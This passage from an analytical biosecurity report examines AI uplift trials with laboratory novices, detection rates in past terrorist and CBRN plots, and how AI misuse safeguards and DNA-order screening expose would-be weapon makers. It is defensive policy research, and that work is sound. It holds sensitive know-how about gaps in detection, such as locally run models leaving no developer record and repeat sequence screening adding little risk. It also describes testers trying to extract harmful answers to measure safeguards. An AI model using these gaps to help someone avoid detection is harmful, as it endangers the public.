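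Most forecasters had expected more uplift. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast of success at all core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
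| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

After learning the result, respondents expected about 7 percent of a group with AI access to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. For a hypothetical repeat in which AI raised success fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, their estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled. The risk estimate presumably rose less than the success rate because attackers would face obstacles beyond the laboratory work, including the risk of being caught.

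### Who needed fewer attempts

The table shows the share of each group that succeeded at each task and the median number of attempts. Micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) was a warm-up exercise.

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with AI | Median attempts, internet only | Median attempts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
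| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, lists "completing tasks with fewer attempts" among the signs that AI helped. The median number of attempts supports this for the two easiest tasks but not for the other three.

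In cell culture, the difference is one attempt. If the detection risk per attempt (*d*) were 10 percent, one fewer failure would raise an actor's chance of remaining undetected by about 11 percent (1 / 0.9). With AI, the middle half of the counts apparently spanned three attempts instead of six, so AI may have prevented some of the longest runs of failures. Those runs would matter most if authorities act only after several reports.

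Hong and colleagues do not say whose attempts these figures cover. Their phrase attempts "to succeed" suggests that they left out everyone who never succeeded. That would bias the comparison, because it would exclude the people who failed most often, and more of them from the internet group.

The potter example shows how much counting only successes could understate the reduction in failures. Suppose she can fire at most ten times and AI doubles her chance of success per firing from 10 to 20 percent. The average number of failures then falls by 23 percent among potters who succeed (from 3.6 to 2.8), but by 39 percent among all potters (from 5.9 to 3.6).

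The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If AI helped capable people succeed sooner but encouraged others to keep trying without success, attempts per success would fall while total failures rose. This is plausible, since more people in the AI group started the tasks.

The low median number of attempts at the hardest tasks is also puzzling. If everyone had an even chance of success within two attempts, about 82 percent would succeed within five, but fewer than a fifth of participants succeeded at any of these tasks. If the counts cover only successes, a few people succeeded quickly and most had little chance however long they tried. If they cover everyone, most people made only a couple of attempts before they gave up or ran out of time. AI would reduce exposure to detection very differently in these two cases.

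It is also unclear what counted as an attempt. The researchers scored each sample participants submitted, and success in cell culture required three good samples in a row. If each sample was an attempt, success took at least three attempts, so a median of three among those who succeeded would mean that at least half of them had no failed samples.

### What six days saved means

People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02). Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in speed for the other tasks, although one of their two tests also showed a speed advantage for people with AI in micropipetting (P = 0.016).

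The six-day figure counts anyone who had not succeeded by the end as having taken the full 53 days, so part of the difference comes from more people succeeding rather than from the same people working faster. A rough calculation that ignores dropouts puts the gap at about four days among those who succeeded.

The time saved in cell culture did not shorten the work as a whole. By the same measure, completing all three core tasks took an average of 52 days in both groups, because almost nobody finished. Someone who keeps cells alive a week sooner but then gets stuck at the next stage is exposed to detection for as long as before.

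Acting faster can even increase exposure. In the cloning task, participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them. Those with AI made their first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as those without it. In a real effort, an early order for the wrong material adds a purchase that someone might notice without bringing success closer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and suggests that requests recorded as correct were often less useful than they seemed. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested cloning materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of those 56 had asked for several items, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another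 four used the wrong method.

That left 29 people whose final approach could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. More than half of those who requested materials therefore ended with an attempt that was certain to fail, regardless of their manual skill. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, so AI probably caused some of these failures.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Replacing an approach that can never work with one that sometimes does is mainly a technical gain. It would also spare a person repeated hopeless attempts, but only if they would otherwise have kept going.

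### What the trial leaves out

Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so participants never had to find a supplier or explain a purchase. It also separated the tasks, so a failure in one did not set back another. In a real project, a late failure can use up something that took weeks to make and send the person back to an earlier stage. Each failure in the trial therefore created less work and fewer new purchases than it would in a real project.

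Participants also faced no penalty for failing and could submit another sample, which may have made them less careful. Someone who feared discovery might prepare for longer and fail less often, so the trial could understate the success probability per attempt (*p*) for a cautious actor. It could also overstate *p*, because a secret workshop would probably be worse equipped.

The trial provides little evidence of how long people would persist, because Active Site paid participants by the hour. Eighty-four percent of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti estimates much lower persistence among would-be weapon makers.

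Nobody was trying to detect the participants, and they could not ask other people for help. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post. These limits make sense for studying a person working alone, but they mean the trial cannot show whether AI reduces the risk of detection by replacing an accomplice, who might talk.

### Other trials and newer models

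A much smaller trial recorded failures better. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common three-day biology exercise. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could make at most two attempts.

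On the first attempt, one person in the internet group, which had no AI, and three in the AI group completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were three and four, but the final chemical test confirmed the intended product for only two and three of them, respectively. The researchers list every person's result for each day, so readers can also count the failures of people who never succeeded. The internet group failed to finish six of its nine attempts, and the AI group failed to finish three of its seven.

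This first-attempt difference is the clearest sign in either trial that AI reduces failed attempts, but it is very weak evidence. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably prevented some failures and makes the groups harder to compare.

The daily records show that eight of the nine failures came on the second day, so advice about the first or third day could have prevented at most one of them. Some participants also said that the model's long answers slowed them down, so AI that prevents a failure could still lengthen the work.

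Results from computer-based tasks are much more favourable to AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of these percentages.)

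Zhang and colleagues recorded each person's best answer and confidence at regular intervals, which shows how their work developed. But a wrong answer on a screen, unlike a failed experiment, uses up no materials and makes no smell. The confidence ratings may be more relevant to failed attempts. When people with AI said they were certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time, compared with roughly 35 percent for people without it. People this overconfident may begin laboratory work that is bound to fail.

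Developers' system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, have similar limits. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift when novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. A planning exercise can reveal errors that would later cause failure, but not how many attempts a person would need.

The table compares what the three studies with human participants recorded.

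| Study | Attempts | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Median for each task | Days until success | Furthest step reached, chat transcripts, notebooks |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Every attempt, up to two each | Day on which an attempt failed | Daily pass or fail, observers' notes |
| Zhang and colleagues | No laboratory attempts | Answers at regular intervals | Wrong answers, corrections |

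Both laboratory trials used models that are now far behind the best. In an essay for the research organisation METR, a member of the Active Site team notes that developers released four new frontier models while the team's trial was running, and proposes running such trials about every six months. The team member puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million and argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

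More recent evidence about laboratory work comes mostly from testing models without novices. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but seldom chose the right next one.

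That skill matters greatly after a failure, because a poor choice of what to change leads to another failure. However, a short hint often produced the right answer, so a user who knows what to ask might get much better advice. The tasks came from drug discovery and genomics research, where the right decision may be harder to find than in a well-documented procedure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test closer to routine work, with 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data, including data from failed experiments.

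Professional scientists also seem to benefit less from AI in laboratory work than in their other work, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall covers in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks mixed. Neither finding rules out that AI reduces failures, since a scientist could complete the same number of experiments with less waste.

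### What a trial should record

A trial designed to measure exposure would log every attempt at every stage, using a definition of "attempt" fixed in advance. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that participants can try even if they failed the previous one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. These records would show whether AI prevents failures at stages that are quick and private or at those that need new supplies.

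Researchers should publish the full distribution of attempts as well as the median. Suppose each of the three people in one group fails twice before succeeding, while in a second group one person never fails, one fails twice and one fails ten times. The median number of failures is two in both groups. But if *d* were 10 percent, on average 81 percent of the first group would succeed undetected, compared with 72 percent of the second. With complete records, an analyst could repeat this calculation for any value of *d*.

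A trial should count the materials people request, the materials they use and the separate orders they place. Someone who orders six items to be sure of having the right two may fail less often but leave more purchases to notice. The trial should also record preparation, hands-on work and waiting time separately. If AI replaced three careless attempts with one careful attempt that took as long as all three, it would remove the traces of two failures without shortening the effort.

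Researchers already watch for accidents to keep participants safe, and they could also note which ones would have brought in outsiders. This would show whether AI makes the most conspicuous failures rarer or only the minor ones, though it would not give a value for *d*.

People who quit are the hardest to record, and a study of database programming, *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), shows why they matter. When participants could only search the web, they completed 5 of 16 tasks, ran out of time on 6 and abandoned 5. When they could also use a language model, they completed 32 of 43, ran out of time on 8 and abandoned 3. An analysis limited to completed tasks would omit 11 of the 16 tasks without AI but only 11 of the 43 with it.

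For each person who stops, a laboratory trial should record the number of failures, the stage reached and the reason for stopping. Losing interest, running out of time and deciding that the method cannot work have different implications for the attempt budget (*n*). Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing the size of the trial on how readily people quit. They would want at least 100 people in the AI group if a determined actor has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure.

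A trial could also penalize failure. For example, every participant could receive a bonus, and a randomly chosen half of each group could lose part of it after each failed attempt. If the penalty made people with AI much more careful, the existing trials would understate how far AI could reduce failures for someone afraid of being caught.

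## What records of past plots show about the speed of detection

Laboratory trials cannot supply a detection rate because nobody is trying to catch the participants, so the obvious alternative is records of real terrorist plots. These records show roughly how long plotters stay free, and that groups tend to be arrested much sooner than people acting alone. But they show very little about how often a failed attempt leads to detection.

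### How long jihadist plots lasted

*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) gave the first public estimate of how long terrorist plots last. Kaplan found 35 jihadist plots to attack Americans that ended between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. The authorities arrested the plotters in 28 cases, and in the other seven the plotters carried out or attempted an attack.

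Court papers rarely give the day a plot began, so Kaplan looked for the earliest and latest plausible start dates and found both for 30 of the 35 plots. In one California case, a man received instructions in December 2004 to recruit others and obtain guns, and an accomplice was researching a target by 19 May 2005. The plot ended on 31 August 2005, so it lasted between 104 and 273 days. Kaplan treated every start date between a plot's earliest and latest dates as equally likely.

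He also corrected for plots that had not yet ended. A plot that began in early 2011 would appear in the data only if it had ended by the end of June, so the latest plots in the sample are disproportionately short. He therefore divided the probability of each observed duration by the probability that a plot with that start date would have ended within the study period. The corrected average is 270 days, with a standard error of about 40, and 95 percent of plots last between 33 and 750 days.

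Kaplan counted an arrest as one of the two ways a plot can end, so he did not correct for arrests that cut plots short. The 270 days are therefore not the time a plot would take if nobody intervened. Dividing the 28 arrests by the total duration of the 35 plots, which lasted 0.74 years on average, still gives a crude rate of about 1.1 arrests per plot per year (28 / (35 × 0.74)).

That calculation assumes a constant rate, which fits the data badly. If plots ended at a constant rate, about 10 percent of them would be over within 30 days. Kaplan rejected this model (P = 0.006) in favour of one in which plotters first settle on a target and method, then arrange and carry out the attack. In the simplest version, both phases have the same average length, and the probability that a plot lasts longer than *t* days is

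(1 + *μt*)e<sup>−*μt*</sup>, with *μ* = 0.0074

Only about 2 percent of plots then end within 30 days. The rate at which the remaining plots end, by arrest or attack, rises from about 0.5 per year at one month to 2 per year at twelve months.

Accumulating evidence should produce a rising rate, but investigators can also choose when to make an arrest. In August 2006, a man cooperating with the FBI went with one of the Fort Dix plotters to scout the New Jersey military base the group meant to attack. Arrests followed in May 2007, so the authorities had known about the plot for at least eight months. In cases like this, the time to arrest may depend more on how long it takes to build a prosecution than on how long the plot stays hidden.

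### Lone actors and groups

*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2014) covers 264 completed or prevented incidents and 314 people indicted in federal cases since 1980. Members of groups stayed free for an average of 370 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with more than 1,900 days for lone actors. Righetti, citing the same research, reports that 50 percent of group members and 80 percent of lone actors stayed free for over a year.

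If the arrest rate is a constant *λ* per year, the share still free after *t* years is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. For lone actors, *λ* is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 a year, and for groups it is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 a year. The last row of the table shows the average time to arrest implied by each rate.

| | Lone actors | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average time to arrest | over 1,900 days | 370 days |
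| Share still free after a year | 80% | 50% |
| Constant rate that fits this share | 0.22 a year | 0.69 a year |
| Average time this rate predicts | about 1,640 days | about 530 days |

The constant rate fits lone actors tolerably and groups poorly. At a constant rate with an average of 370 days, only 37 percent of group members would have lasted a year, but half did. Arrests of group members must have been rarer at first and more frequent later, as in Kaplan's data. For lone actors the mismatch is in the other direction, which suggests that a few lasted a very long time.

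The average for lone actors covers few people. They made up about 6 percent of the terrorists in the data, or roughly 19 people if that share refers to everyone indicted, but accounted for 65 of the 264 incidents. One person who evaded arrest for almost 18 years, as the mail bomber Ted Kaczynski did, would raise an average over 19 people by around 250 days.

Smith and colleagues found no difference in planning time between lone actors and groups. This otherwise looks odd, but the number of incidents per person probably explains it too. The 1,900 days seem to measure careers that often included several attacks, whereas estimating weapons risk requires the time from the start of an effort to its first success.

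If the two rates are taken at face value, working faster would help groups more than lone actors. Suppose a project needs a year on average to succeed and its members never give up. Under the race formula, a lone actor would have an 82 percent chance of succeeding before arrest and a group would have a 59 percent chance. If AI halved the time needed, these chances would rise to 90 and 74 percent, a gain of about 8 percentage points for the lone actor and 15 for the group.

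Groups also do more that others can notice. The records contain 8.4 preparatory acts per incident for groups and 2.5 for lone actors, and many of the groups' acts were meetings, which informants can attend. Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues later set out to test whether plots with more preparatory acts or longer planning are more likely to fail (*Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*). They had found no earlier research on the question.

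This is the closest that research on conventional terrorism comes to studying *d*, but a preparatory act is not a failed attempt. Court records may also list more acts for plots that investigators watched closely, and those plots are the most likely to end in arrest. Any link between the number of acts and failure could therefore partly reflect how thoroughly the acts were recorded.

### Plotters who tell other people

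Many lone actors talk about their plans, a behavior researchers call leakage. Published figures for how many do so range from 21 to 76 percent, largely because the studies count different things. *Lone actor terrorist attack planning and preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 lone actors and found that 26 percent revealed specific intentions about their attacks, while 86 percent told others about their extremist convictions.

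Righetti cites two further studies. Ellis and colleagues found that 21 percent shared some details of a planned attack, close to the narrower of Schuurman's two measures. Hamm and Spaaij's figure of 76 percent counts any kind of leakage.

Righetti treats leaks of specific information as a rough sign that someone would fail at the operational side of an attack, so at most 74 to 80 percent could succeed. However, a leak is only an opportunity for detection. If one leaker in three were arrested as a result (an invented figure), leaks would lead to the arrest of about 9 percent of lone actors under Schuurman's narrow definition of a leak and 25 percent under Hamm and Spaaij's.

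Schuurman and colleagues found that lone actors generally leaked information months or years before an attack. Much of this leakage may therefore come before the first attempt, in which case having fewer failed attempts would not reduce it.

How the authorities find people depends partly on whom they are watching. Professional Security's *lone actor terror study* summarises research on 120 lone actors across Europe, led by the British defence institute RUSI. Intelligence work led to 88 percent of the religiously motivated terrorists who were caught, while chance played a part in the discovery of 40 percent of the right-wing extremists. A detection rate from one group could be badly wrong for the other.

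### Attempts to obtain unconventional weapons

START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots. Righetti used a version with 581 cases to estimate how often people who want such a weapon obtain one.

| Cases | Recorded | Obtained a weapon | Share |
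|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals seeking biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

The last row looks the most relevant to AI-assisted novices, but it has so few cases that the 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 34 percent. It also combines easy and difficult projects. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports that about half of the biological events in the database involved toxins, which are poisons made by organisms and cannot spread from person to person.

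The success and failure counts in this table do not show how many individuals were detected. Police may have stopped all, some or none of the 38 who sought a biological agent and did not get one. Some may have lost interest, and others may have tried and produced nothing. The database's predecessor had a separate code for plots that failed to yield a viable weapon, so an analyst could separate some technical failures from arrests. The successes may also include people whom the authorities arrested after they had obtained a weapon.

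The database also counts events rather than attempts, so someone who failed ten times in private before being arrested would normally appear once, while a group that carried out ten attacks could appear ten times. Cults, mainly Aum Shinrikyo, account for 44 of the 593 events in the version Binder describes.

Binder reports that perpetrators are known to have abandoned 32 plots, and that at least 12 of these led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In a model of weapons development, those 12 efforts count as ending without interdiction, but the police still faced a threat from conventional weapons.

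### Efforts that never enter the records

All of these sources omit people whom nobody noticed. A plot usually enters a database because it led to an attack, an arrest or a news report. For example, START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* requires substantial evidence in open sources before researchers include a plot.

Righetti notes only about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. They could be wrong, but if they are right, the public record contains about one case in thirty.

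A worked example shows how such a gap affects a detection rate. Suppose 100 people start a project and face, on average, a steady arrest rate of 0.5 a year and a combined rate of 2 a year for giving up or carrying out an attack. Twenty of them will be arrested. Suppose 5 of the rest attack and 75 give up unnoticed.

The records would then contain 25 cases, of which 20 (80 percent) ended in arrest, the same share as in Kaplan's sample. Those 25 would have lasted 0.4 years on average, because plotters who would have taken longer had usually given up by then. Dividing the 20 arrests by the cases' combined length of 10 years gives an arrest rate of 2 a year, four times the true rate. Kaplan's corrections would not remove this error, since he also leaves out plots that are abandoned without intervention.

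An average time to arrest also leaves out people who are still active and have never been caught. They may be the hardest to detect, and leaving them out also makes detection look faster than it is. Arrests that are kept secret, by contrast, make detection look rarer than it is.

The share of attacks in the CBRN database can depend heavily on how events came to be recorded. All 22 events that Binder lists for anti-abortion extremists were attacks, compared with 2 of the 22 for right-wing extremists. Part of this difference may be real, but the database is probably missing abandoned and foiled anti-abortion plots, because it seems unlikely that no anti-abortion extremist ever planned such an attack and then gave up or got caught.

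The record also depends on what governments publish. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, but only two others from 1990 to 2024. Binder attributes the high share of individual perpetrators from the United States, about 35 percent, mainly to the openness of its courts.

### From a yearly rate to a risk per attempt

Even a perfectly accurate yearly arrest rate would not be enough to calculate *d*. In Smith and colleagues' figures, a lone actor has a 20 percent chance of being arrested within a year. An analyst could spread that chance evenly over the attempts made in that year, but the result would depend almost entirely on how long an attempt takes.

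| Time per attempt | *d* for a lone actor | *d* for a group |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| One month | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Three months | 5.4% | 16% |

This conversion also assumes that a failure adds no exposure beyond the time it takes, so a month that ends in a fire carries the same risk as a month of reading. Under this assumption, AI that made attempts more reliable without shortening the project would not lower exposure. The analyst has therefore assumed much of the answer they wanted to get from the data.

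The plots behind the yearly rates were also mostly conventional. Of the 30 that Kaplan could date, one involved a radiological "dirty bomb" and none involved a chemical or biological weapon. As in Strom and colleagues' sample, few would have involved a long series of attempts. The purchases that draw attention to a bomber also differ from those of someone setting up a laboratory.

### What a usable dataset would contain

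To estimate *d* directly, researchers would need to count failed attempts and how many of them led to detection and interdiction before the next attempt. For each failure, they would need to know the date, what traces it left, if any, and whether anyone noticed or reported them. They would also need separate dates for the first report, the authorities' recognition of a possible weapons project, and the arrest or seizure. The Fort Dix case shows how far apart the last two can be.

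Researchers would also have to select efforts by how they began, not how they ended, or the dataset would have the same bias towards arrests and attacks. As in a laboratory trial, they should record why each person stopped, since stopping is an effect of exposure only when the person stopped out of fear of being caught.

The history of biological terrorism may include too few cases for such a dataset to be large enough. If 5 of 100 recorded failures led to interdiction, the estimate of *d* would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 11 percent. A potter who succeeds in one firing out of ten, and never gives up, would have an 85 percent chance of eventually succeeding if *d* were 2 percent and a 50 percent chance if it were 11 percent.

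Intelligence agencies probably hold the best existing material, and Kaplan suggests applying his methods to it. Binder argues that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. He thinks interviews with perpetrators, in prison or after release, could add a great deal, although they would be expensive and raise ethical problems. Some perpetrators gave up on an unconventional weapon before they were arrested for a conventional plot, and they could describe failures that nobody noticed at the time and that police files are least likely to include.

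## How AI services and purchase screening add exposure

Most of the plots in these records took place before AI chatbots existed and before governments set detailed rules for DNA orders. Both create new opportunities for detection. A person who asks an AI service why an experiment failed may fail less often afterwards, which can lower their exposure, but the question also leaves a record that can raise it. Each order for replacement supplies leaves a record too.

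### Questions that leave a record

When the potter's glaze cracks, she can look in a library book without anyone knowing why. If she asks an AI model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives her question. The question may reveal more than the failure did, because a neighbour who smells smoke has to guess at the cause, while anyone who reads her messages can tell what she is making and how far she has got.

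*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might respond to harmful requests. Software checks each request and answer, blocks the harmful ones and logs the incident. A user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the incidents are serious enough, an employee reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also checks identities, so a banned user who tries to open a new account is likely to attract more suspicion.

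Some developers also give different users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Only organisations vetted by Anthropic can use Mythos, and life scientists apply through a separate verification programme. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened, so the safeguards seem to hinder ordinary science only slightly.

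A safeguard can pass a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 did this with certain biology and chemistry requests when it launched in June 2026. The user still gets some help, so the success probability per attempt (*p*) may rise, but by less than if Fable 5 had answered.

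Verification exposes users earlier than monitoring does, because the company knows who they are before they ask anything. It also applies to people with laboratory skills, who might otherwise be hard for a monitor to tell apart from other professionals. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days to check for misuse.

Asking a model for advice adds no exposure if the user runs it on their own hardware, because the developer never receives the questions. The user still has to buy supplies and may confide in a friend, and either could expose them.

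A record is only the first of the four steps from a trace to interdiction, and two well-known cases of conventional violence show how the later steps can fail. In January 2025, a soldier set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it, which they learned only from the investigation that followed. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring detected another user's account and the company banned it, but that person still carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. OpenAI had considered contacting the police, but decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat.

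### How a risk model counts delays and bans

Clymer and colleagues also show how a developer could turn tests of its safeguards into an estimate of risk. Their model covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In simplified form,

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

where *a* is the number of people who try each year, *D* the damage from one success, and *p*(*t*) the chance that someone succeeds after spending time *t*. (Here *p* refers to the whole effort, not to one attempt.) The average covers the different lengths of time that people are willing to spend.

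The risk model treats an AI model's safeguards as a delay. Suppose a user could get answers to a set of questions from an unrestricted AI model in 30 days, and getting the same answers from the protected one takes 20 days longer. The user then has the same chance of success on day 50 that they would have had on day 30, and some users will have given up by then. To measure the delay, the developer pays testers to try to obtain harmful answers and records how long they need.

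The developer simulates bans in the same way, because actually banning testers would interrupt the main test. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, which a separate team estimates by testing the identity checks.

The model assumes that AI affects risk only through time. The safeguards it lists include reporting users to the authorities, but its formula has no term for arrest, so it probably underestimates how much safeguards reduce risk. Suppose someone would need six months with an unrestricted model, and safeguards add six more. In Righetti's estimates of patience, the share of people willing to continue falls from 16 to 8 percent. If reports to the police stopped one in five of those who remained, the share still continuing would be 6.4 percent.

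The delay also gives other people more time to notice. At the arrest rate for lone actors in Smith and colleagues' data, police would catch about 11 percent of people during the extra six months. Together, the two effects would leave fewer than 6 percent.

In a simulation with example figures, Clymer and colleagues suppose that an AI developer's safeguards suddenly stop working completely. Risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because people need time to complete their attempts. The developer can use that time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. If better AI shortened the attempts, both the developer and the police would have less time to react.

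### Checks that recur with each order

A failed attempt that uses up supplies leads to another order, and sellers can check each order. Screening is most developed for synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. The seller compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies took the first steps toward screening after scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, and by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software for voluntary use.

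Software that compares the same sequence with the same list should give the same answer every time, so repeat orders are not independent chances of detection. If the first order has a 30 percent chance of raising an alarm, the chance after ten orders is still 30 percent. It would be 97 percent if the orders were independent. Sequence screening therefore works mainly as a barrier at the first order and adds little to the detection risk per attempt (*d*) afterwards.

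With other checks, the risk of detection does grow with repeated orders. A different employee may handle the second order, the customer may give a different explanation, and a long series of orders may look odd when no single order does. Reports of suspicious chemical purchases rely largely on this kind of seller judgment, so replacement orders for chemicals add more new chances of detection than replacement orders that go through sequence screening.

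### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the strictest US rules on DNA orders to date. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

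The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They may run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that a federal agency has verified. A user can therefore face detection again even without buying new DNA.

Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But the policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although suppliers may choose to screen everyone. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves.

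Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federal grantees, and NTI wants legislators to combine them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cites bipartisan support, including a letter in which five Republicans and five Democrats urged the White House to make screening mandatory.

Binding rules on DNA orders are still a proposal in the European Union. The European Commission presented its Biotech Act in December 2025, which would place controls on a list of sensitive synthetic sequences. Health ministers first debated the Act on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The position they adopted that day concerned a separate directive.

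The United Kingdom relies on DSIT's 2024 *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. A minister confirmed in February 2026 that the guidance is voluntary, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). In August, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering a law. One option would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and to inform the authorities.

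Older laws require sellers of certain chemicals to report suspicious transactions. EU Regulation 2019/1148 does this for listed chemicals that can be used to make explosives, and the Poisons Act 1972 imposes a similar duty in Great Britain. In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act requires sellers of listed drug-making chemicals to report unusual transactions. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to address explosives, poisons and illegal drugs, so the laws cover weapons development only partly.

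| Place | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | DNA screening for recipients of federal life sciences funding | Binding as a condition of funding, with full force from October 2027 |
| United States | DNA screening for other buyers | Bills in Congress |
| European Union | Controls on listed synthetic sequences | Proposal |
| United Kingdom | DNA screening | Voluntary guidance, with a law under consideration |
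| European Union and Great Britain | Reports of suspicious transactions in listed chemicals | Binding |
| United States | Reports of unusual transactions in listed drug-making chemicals | Binding |

National rules can have effects abroad because DNA suppliers and AI companies, including Anthropic, serve customers in many countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening because they want access to the US market.

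### What shared records would add

A seller normally knows only about its own orders. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter of June 2026, argues that records help investigators when no single sequence would raise concern on its own. The Belfer Center publication proposes a central system that would use AI to look for patterns across sellers, with mandatory reports when a customer fails a legitimacy check.

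The potter example shows why this could help. Suppose one in 10,000 buyers of a glaze ingredient has a forbidden kiln, and such a buyer has a 60 percent chance of reordering in any month, compared with 5 percent for other buyers. Each monthly reorder then multiplies the odds that the buyer has a forbidden kiln by 12 (0.6 / 0.05). Four in a row raise the odds from one in 10,000 to about two to one. A seller who received only one of the orders would learn almost nothing from it.

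That result assumes that innocent buyers reorder at random, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that 5 percent of innocent buyers are pottery schools that reorder every month and the rest never reorder. The first reorder is as informative as before, but each later one makes it slightly more likely that the buyer is a school. After four reorders, the chance that the buyer has a forbidden kiln is only about one in 3,900. Real laboratories resemble the schools because legitimate experiments also fail and scientists also run out of supplies.

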